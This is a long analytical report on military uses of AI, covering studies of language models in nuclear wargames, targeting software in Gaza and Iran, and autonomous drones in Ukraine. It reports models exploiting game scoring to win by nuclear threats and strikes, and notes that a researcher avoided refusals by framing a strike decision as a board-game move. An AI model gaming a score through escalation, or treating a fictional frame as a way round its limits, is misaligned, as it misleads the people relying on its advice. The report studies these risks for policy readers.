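In Payne's game, territory moved towards the side that chose the higher rung of the escalation ladder, and a bigger gap between the rungs moved more of it. A lead of five points won the game. When Claude played itself, one copy was behind by 3.95 points. Two turns later, it threatened its opponent's cities while the opponent made a lesser nuclear threat, and it won on that turn. The threat gained territory whether or not it frightened the opponent, whereas a real government gains nothing from a threat that its enemy ignores.

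Another rule gave players a reason to use nuclear weapons early. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne intended this to separate empty threats from credible ones, but it also meant that a small nuclear strike made later threats count for more. The models couldn't see the scoring formula, though they could see how the territory changed after each turn.

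The prompts also encouraged escalation. In the scenario about an imminent nuclear attack, the prompt stated that success required "decisive nuclear action" and that the window for it was closing. Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on turn 4, and its explanation repeated the phrase about the window almost word for word. Some of the models' apparent strategic reasoning may therefore be repetition of the prompt.

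Claude at first answered the same prompt quite differently. It wrote that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could start the war that action was meant to prevent. Its first move was to return its forces to their original positions. That is good advice, close to what Schelling would have wanted an adviser to say.

The rules and prompts probably explain much of why nuclear use was so common overall, but the differences between models must come from the models themselves. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns under the same scoring that Claude and Gemini exploited, and neither copy went beyond nuclear signalling.

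Other games have ended more peacefully. In War on the Rocks, Dustin League and William Dawson describe a game in which AI players managed a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson had expected escalation because of Rivera's and Payne's results. Surprised not to see it, they raised the stakes and ran the game again.

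### One question, five answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons or stopping other countries from acquiring them. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. There were no points to win, which removed the incentive that complicates Payne's results.

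The team put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. CSIS and Scale AI collaborated on the project. Rivera and colleagues listed Scale AI among the companies building military decision systems for the US government, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the team has published its prompts and the models' answers for others to check.

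The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers. ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest, and both are Chinese models, so the country of origin explains little. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. It is hard to say whether these rates are too high, since no human experts answered the same questions and a threat may sometimes be the right choice.

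The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, and 25% for DeepSeek. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give the same answer all five times on about 44% of them, so the 43% figure doesn't mean that the answers were mostly random. But such a model would also give the same answer at least four times on about 84% of prompts, and the tested models did so on only 67%. They must therefore have been much less consistent on some prompts than the average suggests.

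On 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such prompts produced 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. An officer who asked only once would see a confident recommendation with a short justification and no sign that asking again might produce a different recommendation.

The recommendation also depended on which country the model was advising. In otherwise identical situations, the average rate of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in policy. When the team examined a sample of answers in detail, a quarter of those about China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model that predicts North Korea will threaten nuclear war could mislead an American officer who asks it what North Korea will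 do next.

Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. It raised the rate of nuclear answers by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models.

Some of the models' refusals to cooperate in the main test may have come from the answer format, which lacked a suitable option. When the team offered "none of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed to cooperate on conditions, as real advisers would.

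### Asking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that changing the language of a prompt sometimes changes a model's recommendation about nuclear war. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a fictional resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so it could destroy its opponent and win the game without risking retaliation. The prompt described Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

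When Alpha was already certain to win without launching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. When the two countries were level, Sonnet's rate fell from 93% to 17%. Using Japanese made little difference to Sonnet's rate when Alpha would otherwise lose. It also made no clear difference to five other models, including GPT-5.2, that launched in most runs in either language.

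Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in, using the scenario in which Alpha was sure to win.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt in English** | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| **Prompt in Japanese** | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning had more effect than the language of the question. Both columns of the top row used the same English prompt, so a poor translation can't explain the difference.

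Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese draws on it. The models used more moral language in Japanese, including phrases about loss of life. But Sonnet's launches also fell to zero in French when Alpha was sure to win, which the history of Hiroshima doesn't obviously explain. Nobody outside the companies that built the models can check this explanation against the training data.

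A side result may matter more to an army that works only in English. In the main test, Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs. When Touchent also told it to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. The added instruction didn't mention strategy, and an officer hoping for more careful advice could easily add a similar one.

### How far better instructions help

Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, think the warnings about escalation are overstated. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), they reran the peaceful scenario from Rivera's study with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried changes that any user could make.

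Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38%, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score by 48%. Asking the model to write private thoughts before acting also helped. Thoughts about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28%, and thoughts about de-escalation cut it by 57%. With the de-escalation prompt, the model took no nuclear actions. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

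These are large effects for fewer than 50 extra words. However, they come from one small model and ten runs of each version, and the nations still escalated over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A model that never resists an invasion would score very well on escalation but would be of little use to most governments.

Lowering the temperature can also hide how close a model was to giving a different answer. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and a lower setting would probably have made their models more consistent. But suppose a model has a 55% probability of recommending a nuclear threat at a temperature of 1. Asking it the same question repeatedly at that setting would show the near-even split. Near zero, the model would recommend the threat almost every time, and its user would take it to be certain.

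The wording of a prompt can also increase escalation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played out a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. Framing the scenario around coercion raised the escalation rate from 10.7% to 28.6%, with increases in all eight models. Elbaum and Panter show that a trained user can reduce escalation, but in a real crisis the people writing the prompts may be frightened or ambitious.

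### From player to adviser

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in all of Payne's games that had a deadline and launched in every English run of Touchent's test, but it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. A single rate of nuclear use for GPT-5.2 would therefore be meaningless. Launching was the winning move in Touchent's test and often helped in Payne's games, while the benchmark had no winning outcome.

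The models may also have treated some of the tasks as fiction. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. This avoided the refusals, but the launch rates may be a poor guide to how a model would respond if it treated the question as real. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling their models that their decisions would have real consequences, but they also named the countries after colours. A fair test would present the same crisis to the same model twice, once as a game and once as a genuine request from a military staff.

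Payne also ran too few games to project his results onto future models. A model that won six of its eight games could have a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models he tested, as he expected, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of his tournament with the new models, which could be calmer or more aggressive.

No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Payne says that nobody is proposing it. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at Princeton whom Jacobs quotes, thinks a more likely danger is that planners with very little time will have stronger incentives to rely on AI.

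The simulations are much better evidence about advice, because models gave recommendations in both the benchmark and Touchent's test. They show most clearly that a recommendation can change with the wording or language, or when the question is repeated. Holbrook's drone experiment suggested that people often defer to a machine's opinion when they can't check it, and a minister in a nuclear crisis has no known right answer to check the advice against.

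Advice that varies when the same question is repeated is also easy to abuse. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a certain question. A staff officer who favours a threat and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer that supports him, and he can show the minister only that one. The minister can see when generals disagree, but would not see the answers the officer left out.

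The minister's staff could reduce this problem with little effort by asking the model the question 50 times, in several wordings and with the options shuffled, and reporting all the answers. The minister would then learn that the model had recommended a threat in ten of the 50 answers, though she would still have to work out whether those ten were right.

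## Field evidence: targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Israel and the United States have used software to propose targets in war, with officers approving the strikes. Gaza and Iran are therefore the closest thing to a real test of how an officer judges proposals with 72 seconds for each. But neither military has published records of how long its officers took or how often they rejected a proposal. Most of the evidence comes from leaks, or from officials and companies defending their own conduct.

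### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's Lavender system proposes people as targets, while its Gospel system proposes buildings. The fullest account of Lavender comes from the magazine +972, whose reporter Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. They said the program learned from data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members. Sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, and officers reviewed the names before strikes.

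Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings that militants may be using and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where analysts had previously found 50 a year. The comparison overstates the software's effect because it sets a daily rate from an 11-day war against a yearly total that includes peacetime. Neither figure shows how many of the targets were correct.

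### Two accounts of Lavender

According to +972's sources, officers approved Lavender's names almost automatically. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) summarises their claims that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name and often confirmed only that the target was male, although they knew that the system misidentified a certain share of people. One officer said he added nothing beyond a "rubber stamp".

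The sources put the known error rate at about 10%, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the entire list in about 26 eight-hour days. If this account is accurate, Lavender is the clearest known case of people approving targets without having real control over the decision.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine every target independently and check it against international law and the military's own rules. Kahn and colleagues, citing 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, also think the early claims about approval within seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

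Suppose a program scores 100,000 men, of whom 5,000 are fighters. The commander's decision about how high a score makes someone a target matters a great deal.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Fighters marked** | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| **Other men marked** | 95 | 1,900 |
| **Share of marked men who are not fighters** | 3% | 30% |

The software is the same in both columns, so the whole difference comes from the commander's choice of threshold. The defenders of the Israeli system are right about that, and +972's own sources agreed that the number of targets depended on where commanders set the threshold. But the quality of the software and its data determines how quickly errors increase as the threshold falls.

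The threshold also doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the names. With the loose threshold, a review that caught 80% of the mistakes and rejected no fighters would reduce the share of wrong names from 30% to 8%. Checking only that each target was male would catch none of the mistakes.

The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they look. A commander who accepts one wrong name in ten has made a human decision about thousands of people, but that doesn't mean anyone has made one about a particular man on the list. Records of review times and rejections could show whether anyone did. The officers' testimony deserves some weight because it reflects badly on them, but without those records the 20-second figure rests on very few people's memories of the first weeks of the war.

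### Maven and the first day of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combined data, matched American units to targets, and suggested the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

People approve a target at several points. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews among those who traditionally take part. Maven is now used between the first intelligence and the later reviews. Before the attack on Iran, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, according to people involved in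 the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

How much time Maven saves is hard to establish. An American official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) spoke of turning hours or even days into seconds. Kahn and colleagues report a far smaller saving, writing that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had earlier cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. But the figures they give with this claim are for staff (20 people instead of more than 2,000), and a smaller team doesn't necessarily finish a target list sooner.

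The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of such technology remain untested. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, provide one of the few public comparisons with people. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its score fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since then, and the test covered recognising objects in images, which is only part of choosing a target.

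US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This figure measures the pace of the strikes, not how long anyone had to review each target.

The same rate of missile strikes can follow very different amounts of review, because planners can approve targets weeks before a war and many teams can work at once. If 20 teams had each worked on the list for ten hours a day over five days, every target would have had an hour of a team's attention. If a single team had approved them all on the first day, each would have had at most 86 seconds.

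Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Their account is better evidence of haste than the strike rate, though they were anonymous and did not say how long reviews took.

It is also unclear how much of the tempo was due to AI. David Deptula, who helped plan the American air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, counted about 150 separate targets attacked on its first day. But most bombs dropped in that war were unguided, and an aircraft with precision weapons can hit several targets in one flight. Better weapons could therefore explain much of the increase.

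### A chatbot in the targeting system

Maven also included Claude, a commercial language model made by Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses. Human Rights Watch says that American forces reportedly relied on Maven and Claude together to identify priority targets and help select munitions. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting targets.

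The Decoder's figure for targets the model proposed is suspiciously close to the number of targets struck. If both were right, American forces would have attacked nearly everything the model proposed, so someone may have confused the two figures.

A language model could have done anything from summarising a file to ranking a thousand sites, and these tasks carry different risks. Rankings may change when a user rewords the question, as recommendations did in the nuclear simulations. Even an accurate summary will be out of date if the underlying file is.

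### The school in Minab

At about 10.45 on the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at at least 182.

Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian force whose naval bases the Americans were attacking. The missiles had not gone astray, and the school was evidently on the target list.

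The school had once been part of the Guard compound. Satellite images show a single site in 2013, but by 2016 they show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. But the main American targeting database still classified the building as a Guard facility. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the New York Times, says Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

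One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Seven years later, American intelligence still had the correct information, but the people choosing targets apparently never saw it.

According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times found that targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with commercial satellite images, which had already captured the school's fence and playground by 2019. Either the staff's images were older than reported, or somebody looked at them without recognising a school. Newer images would solve the first problem, but staff might still fail to recognise a school in them.

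CNN reported in July that Pentagon databases had carried warnings that some Iranian target records were outdated, and that senior commanders had approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. It is unclear whether the school's record carried a warning. If it did, the warning was correct and people overrode it.

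### What part the software played

Officials who worked on the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials didn't know why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

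Both statements could be true, because software can work as its contract requires while its users assume that it does more. An officer who assumes somebody has checked a file because no warning appeared makes an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the experiment with West Point cadets did not test. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

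Others blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the Minab strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

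An even closer precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. The CIA proposed the target because it believed the building housed a Yugoslav arms agency. Several databases gave the embassy's old address, and an intelligence officer's doubts did not stop the strike. These failures led to the strike long before Maven existed.

AI might still have made such a disaster more likely by letting planners use more records. Suppose one target record in 500 is wrong enough to cause a massacre and nobody rechecks the records. The chance that the first day's targets include at least one such record is 26% with 150 targets and 86% with 1,000. The error rate per target is the same in both cases, so a military that tracked only that rate would see no deterioration.

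Planners could have used some of the time Maven saved to recheck the older files, but the Pentagon had cut the staff who might have done it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of its civilian-harm units, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school site, though officials were unsure whether a reviewer would have flagged it.

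Human Rights Watch argues that a military that chooses a faster method cannot then blame poor checks on a lack of time. That seems right for the opening day of a war whose date the attackers chose, but much less so for a ship's captain with a missile approaching, who did not choose to have so little time.

The public evidence suggests that the strike resulted from old data and hurried checking, with misplaced trust in Maven as one contributing cause. It doesn't support the claim that AI mistook a school for a base, because the known error was in a database entry made years before the war. The site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day, but the published accounts don't establish whether that recommendation came mainly from an algorithm or from the staff. They also don't establish who gave the final approval or how long that person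 spent on it.

The Pentagon has the records that could answer these questions. Officials said its report on the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike by late September.

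That month, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". This is a legal judgement about precautions, and it would apply whether a person or a program was supposed to verify the target.

Even the full report could not show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous for civilians. That would require comparing the rates of mistaken strikes with and without Maven, for similar targets under similar time pressure. A careful planner using Maven might notice a school that an exhausted planner with paper files would miss, but the avoided strike would not be reported in the news.

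### Whether any of this was escalation

Targeting software is not known to have caused escalation between states in either war. In Gaza, Israel used Lavender against members of armed groups. In Iran, the United States and Israel started the war deliberately, and Iran responded with strikes across the region, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. The US Army's report on their deaths called the opening attacks on American bases the most intense sustained aerial attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

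Iran would have had ample reason to retaliate even if the school had not been hit. Its leaders may have fought harder because of the children's deaths, but the bombing of the rest of the country began at the same time, so the effect of the school strike is almost impossible to isolate.

A mistaken strike on a country outside the war would be a clearer test of whether targeting errors cause escalation. When the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it killed three Chinese citizens, and crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing. China suspended military contacts but did not retaliate with force, and the United States apologised and later paid compensation. A similar mistake during a confrontation over Taiwan might end differently, and software that lets planners strike many more sites using the same outdated databases would make such a mistake more likely.

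Targeting software could also encourage a government to start a war. Before the attack on Iran, Pentagon officials had to find strikes they thought would paralyse its military before it could respond. A leader who believes in such a plan may be more willing to attack, as the players in Schneider's wargame were when they had a cyber weapon.

No public evidence shows that Maven influenced the decision to attack Iran, and the United States has started other wars with high hopes without using AI. Determining whether Maven played a role would require knowing what estimates President Trump received of how much Iran could still fire back after the first day, and whether anyone had used Maven to produce them.

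## Field evidence: weapons that choose targets after launch

Officers using Maven and Lavender could reject a target before the strike, but some drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine reportedly choose targets after launch, when nobody can reject them. Only a few such cases are public, and the evidence ranges from one businessman's statement to software that investigators recovered from wreckage.

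### Why jamming leads to autonomy

A small attack drone usually needs two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one to send back video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so the receiver can't pick out the signal.

The command link tends to fail near the target, where steering matters most. Suppose a jammer beside the target transmits with the same power as a pilot 10 km away. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. Because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the pilot's when the drone is one kilometre from the target.

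The designers have to decide beforehand what the drone will do next. It can abort by turning back, landing or crashing. It can fly on to a target the pilot has already chosen, with software keeping that target in the camera's view. Or it can search for a target and attack it by itself, and only this option makes it an autonomous weapon.

Ukrainian units openly use drones that steer themselves to a target after a pilot has chosen it. Major Danylo Polozhukho, an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said his unit's drones can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last few metres, according to the Ukrainian news report *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* by 24 Kanal. He said the unit does not use drones that select targets without an operator. A drone that steers itself can still hit the wrong thing, for example if a bus pulls in front of the truck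 it is following, but the pilot saw the truck shortly before the strike.

Jammers also block satellite navigation, and software that lets a drone navigate without it doesn't necessarily choose targets. Russia's V2U attack drone finds its way by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The V2U reportedly selects targets too, but a headline about an "AI-guided drone" could refer to either ability.

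Armies can resist jamming without autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't block, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Armies also have other reasons to want autonomy, since a pilot can steer only one drone at a time and a drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect.

Jamming is making autonomy more attractive. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators, and that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Robert Work had worried in 2016 about facing such a competitor, and the official already took it as a fact.

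### The disputed case in Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces allied to the Tripoli government had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, a year earlier with armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel wrote that these weapons needed no data link to an operator and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability. Some news outlets then reported that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time.

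The panel's report doesn't support that claim. It describes what the weapons could do, but it doesn't describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, or identify anyone killed in such an attack. The head of STM, the company that makes the Kargu-2, later said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a reputation to protect, but it also knew the product. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, another Ukrainian news report, describes the Libyan case as a possible autonomous use with no confirmed deaths, which seems right.

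### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test from about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. By his account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked whatever their software recognised in a set area. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told New Scientist, as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports.

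If this account is accurate, people chose the area and software chose every target in it. A person walking at 5 km/h covers more than 800 metres in ten minutes, so even an officer who checked the area just before launch would not have known who was in it when the search began.

The evidence is thin. 24 Kanal notes that nobody has published video or other proof. Kokhanovskyy said piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". On a front line under constant fire, seeing a body from the air doesn't establish which weapon killed the person. The count also leaves most of the ten drones unaccounted for. They may have hit the same few targets, crashed, or struck something the inspection missed.

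Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the subject. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step. He says Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy at the moment of attack but is discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. A successful test would help the companies argue for relaxing it. But he was speaking about something the ministry forbids at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, so it seems less likely that he made the account up.

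Other sources have repeated the story but add little. A later Tom's Hardware article mentions that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024, in a sentence about what a former Ukrainian defence minister told the New York Times. It is unclear whether the minister confirmed this or the writer was recalling Kokhanovskyy's claim. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, suitably begins his assessment with "If accurate". The test probably took place, since the technology was within reach by 2024, but the only evidence for its results is the account of one witness with a stake in the claim.

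### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a cheap Russian drone called a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, selected the exact target during the last part of the flight. The drone instead hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

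The operators had therefore chosen the place, and developers had chosen the kinds of object to attack, which left the software far less to decide than in the Bakhmut test. The drone had no pilot, but its task was narrower than the many headlines calling it "fully autonomous" suggested.

Ukrainian air-defence commanders first inferred from a drone's hardware that it was autonomous. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the drone had an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna. The commanders also said that none of the half-dozen drones in its group gave off radio signals. These observations suggest that nobody was steering the drones by radio, but they don't show that software chose the target. A drone also needs no antenna if it flies to fixed coordinates or is piloted through a fibre-optic cable.

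The software is better evidence. The Russians had not encrypted the computer modules, so investigators could read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code listing which objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, but this identifies only the hardware. Tom's Hardware says investigators recovered modules from this attack and from intact test drones, whereas The Insider says they came from other Russian drones. If The Insider is right, the case depends partly on the assumption that this drone carried the same software as the others.

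Dozens of outlets covered the story, but The Insider and Tom's Hardware both rely on the same newspaper investigation, which used wreckage that Ukraine had collected. Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. This case is still the strongest of these because outside experts could examine physical objects and didn't have to rely on testimony.

The three people died because the drone flew into a building. The software doesn't seem to have mistaken people for propane tanks. A human pilot can also hit a building, but one with a working link might have steered away. Nobody could do that here, apparently because the Molniya's makers had built it without a link, leaving no way to abort after launch.

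The operators sent an explosive drone at fuel tanks in a city, where they could expect civilians, which would have been just as reckless with a pilot. Responsibility for these deaths was therefore easier to assign than Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) suggests in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, when he asks who intended them, given that the operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim". His question is harder to answer for a drone that searches several square kilometres, because its operators may have no particular building or vehicle in mind.

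The case also shows that such a weapon can use a cheap computer. Versions of Nvidia's Jetson Orin module start at $249, and American export controls on chips for AI data centres don't cover them. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the modules in Russia and can't track them after resale. Ukrainian investigators have linked the module to four families of Russian weapons. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This may protect the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise them could fly on and hit something else.

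### What would settle such claims

To prove that a weapon chose its own target, investigators would have to show that nobody was controlling it, that its software could select targets, and that it did so in the attack being investigated.

A fairly complete wreck would help investigators determine whether someone could control the drone in flight, because they could look for antennas, receivers and a spool of cable. Recordings of radio traffic during the flight would also help, but they aren't enough alone, because a drone that transmits nothing may still be able to receive an order to abort.

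Engineers could test what the software was able to do by running a copy on an identical drone and showing it images of the site. They would also need the settings, because the same program might attack immediately in one mode and wait for a person's approval in another.

The best evidence of whether a person or the software chose the target would be the drone's own timestamped log. If a pilot marked a truck at 10.41 and the link failed at 10.42, the drone flew on to a target that a person had chosen. The software chose the truck if it first detected it at 10.44, after the link had failed at 10.41. No such log appears to be public for Libya, Bakhmut or Zaporizhzhia.

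The readable modules from Russian drones suggest that it is sometimes possible to verify afterwards what a drone saw or targeted on a jammed mission, although Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that it is not. But the explosion may destroy the log, the makers could encrypt it in the next version, and whoever holds the wreck decides who may examine it. Armed forces could fit their drones with protected recorders like those on airliners, though few are likely to spend much on one for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once.

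### Runaway drone boats

Operators can also lose control of an unmanned craft that isn't choosing targets. On 23 June 2025, a small support boat was towing an unmanned US Navy vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine came on. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command". The Navy did not reply when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

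Later accounts are more definite. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* says a human participant sent the command. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes a "rogue drone" that escaped human control for only three minutes, a figure that does not appear in DefenseScoop's report. In a Reuters story carried by TRT World as *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, an anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and separate autonomy software.

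A few weeks later, one drone boat stalled during a test, and another hit it at speed and vaulted over its deck. The same source gave the same explanation for this second accident. After the collision, the Pentagon reportedly paused a software contract worth nearly $20 million.

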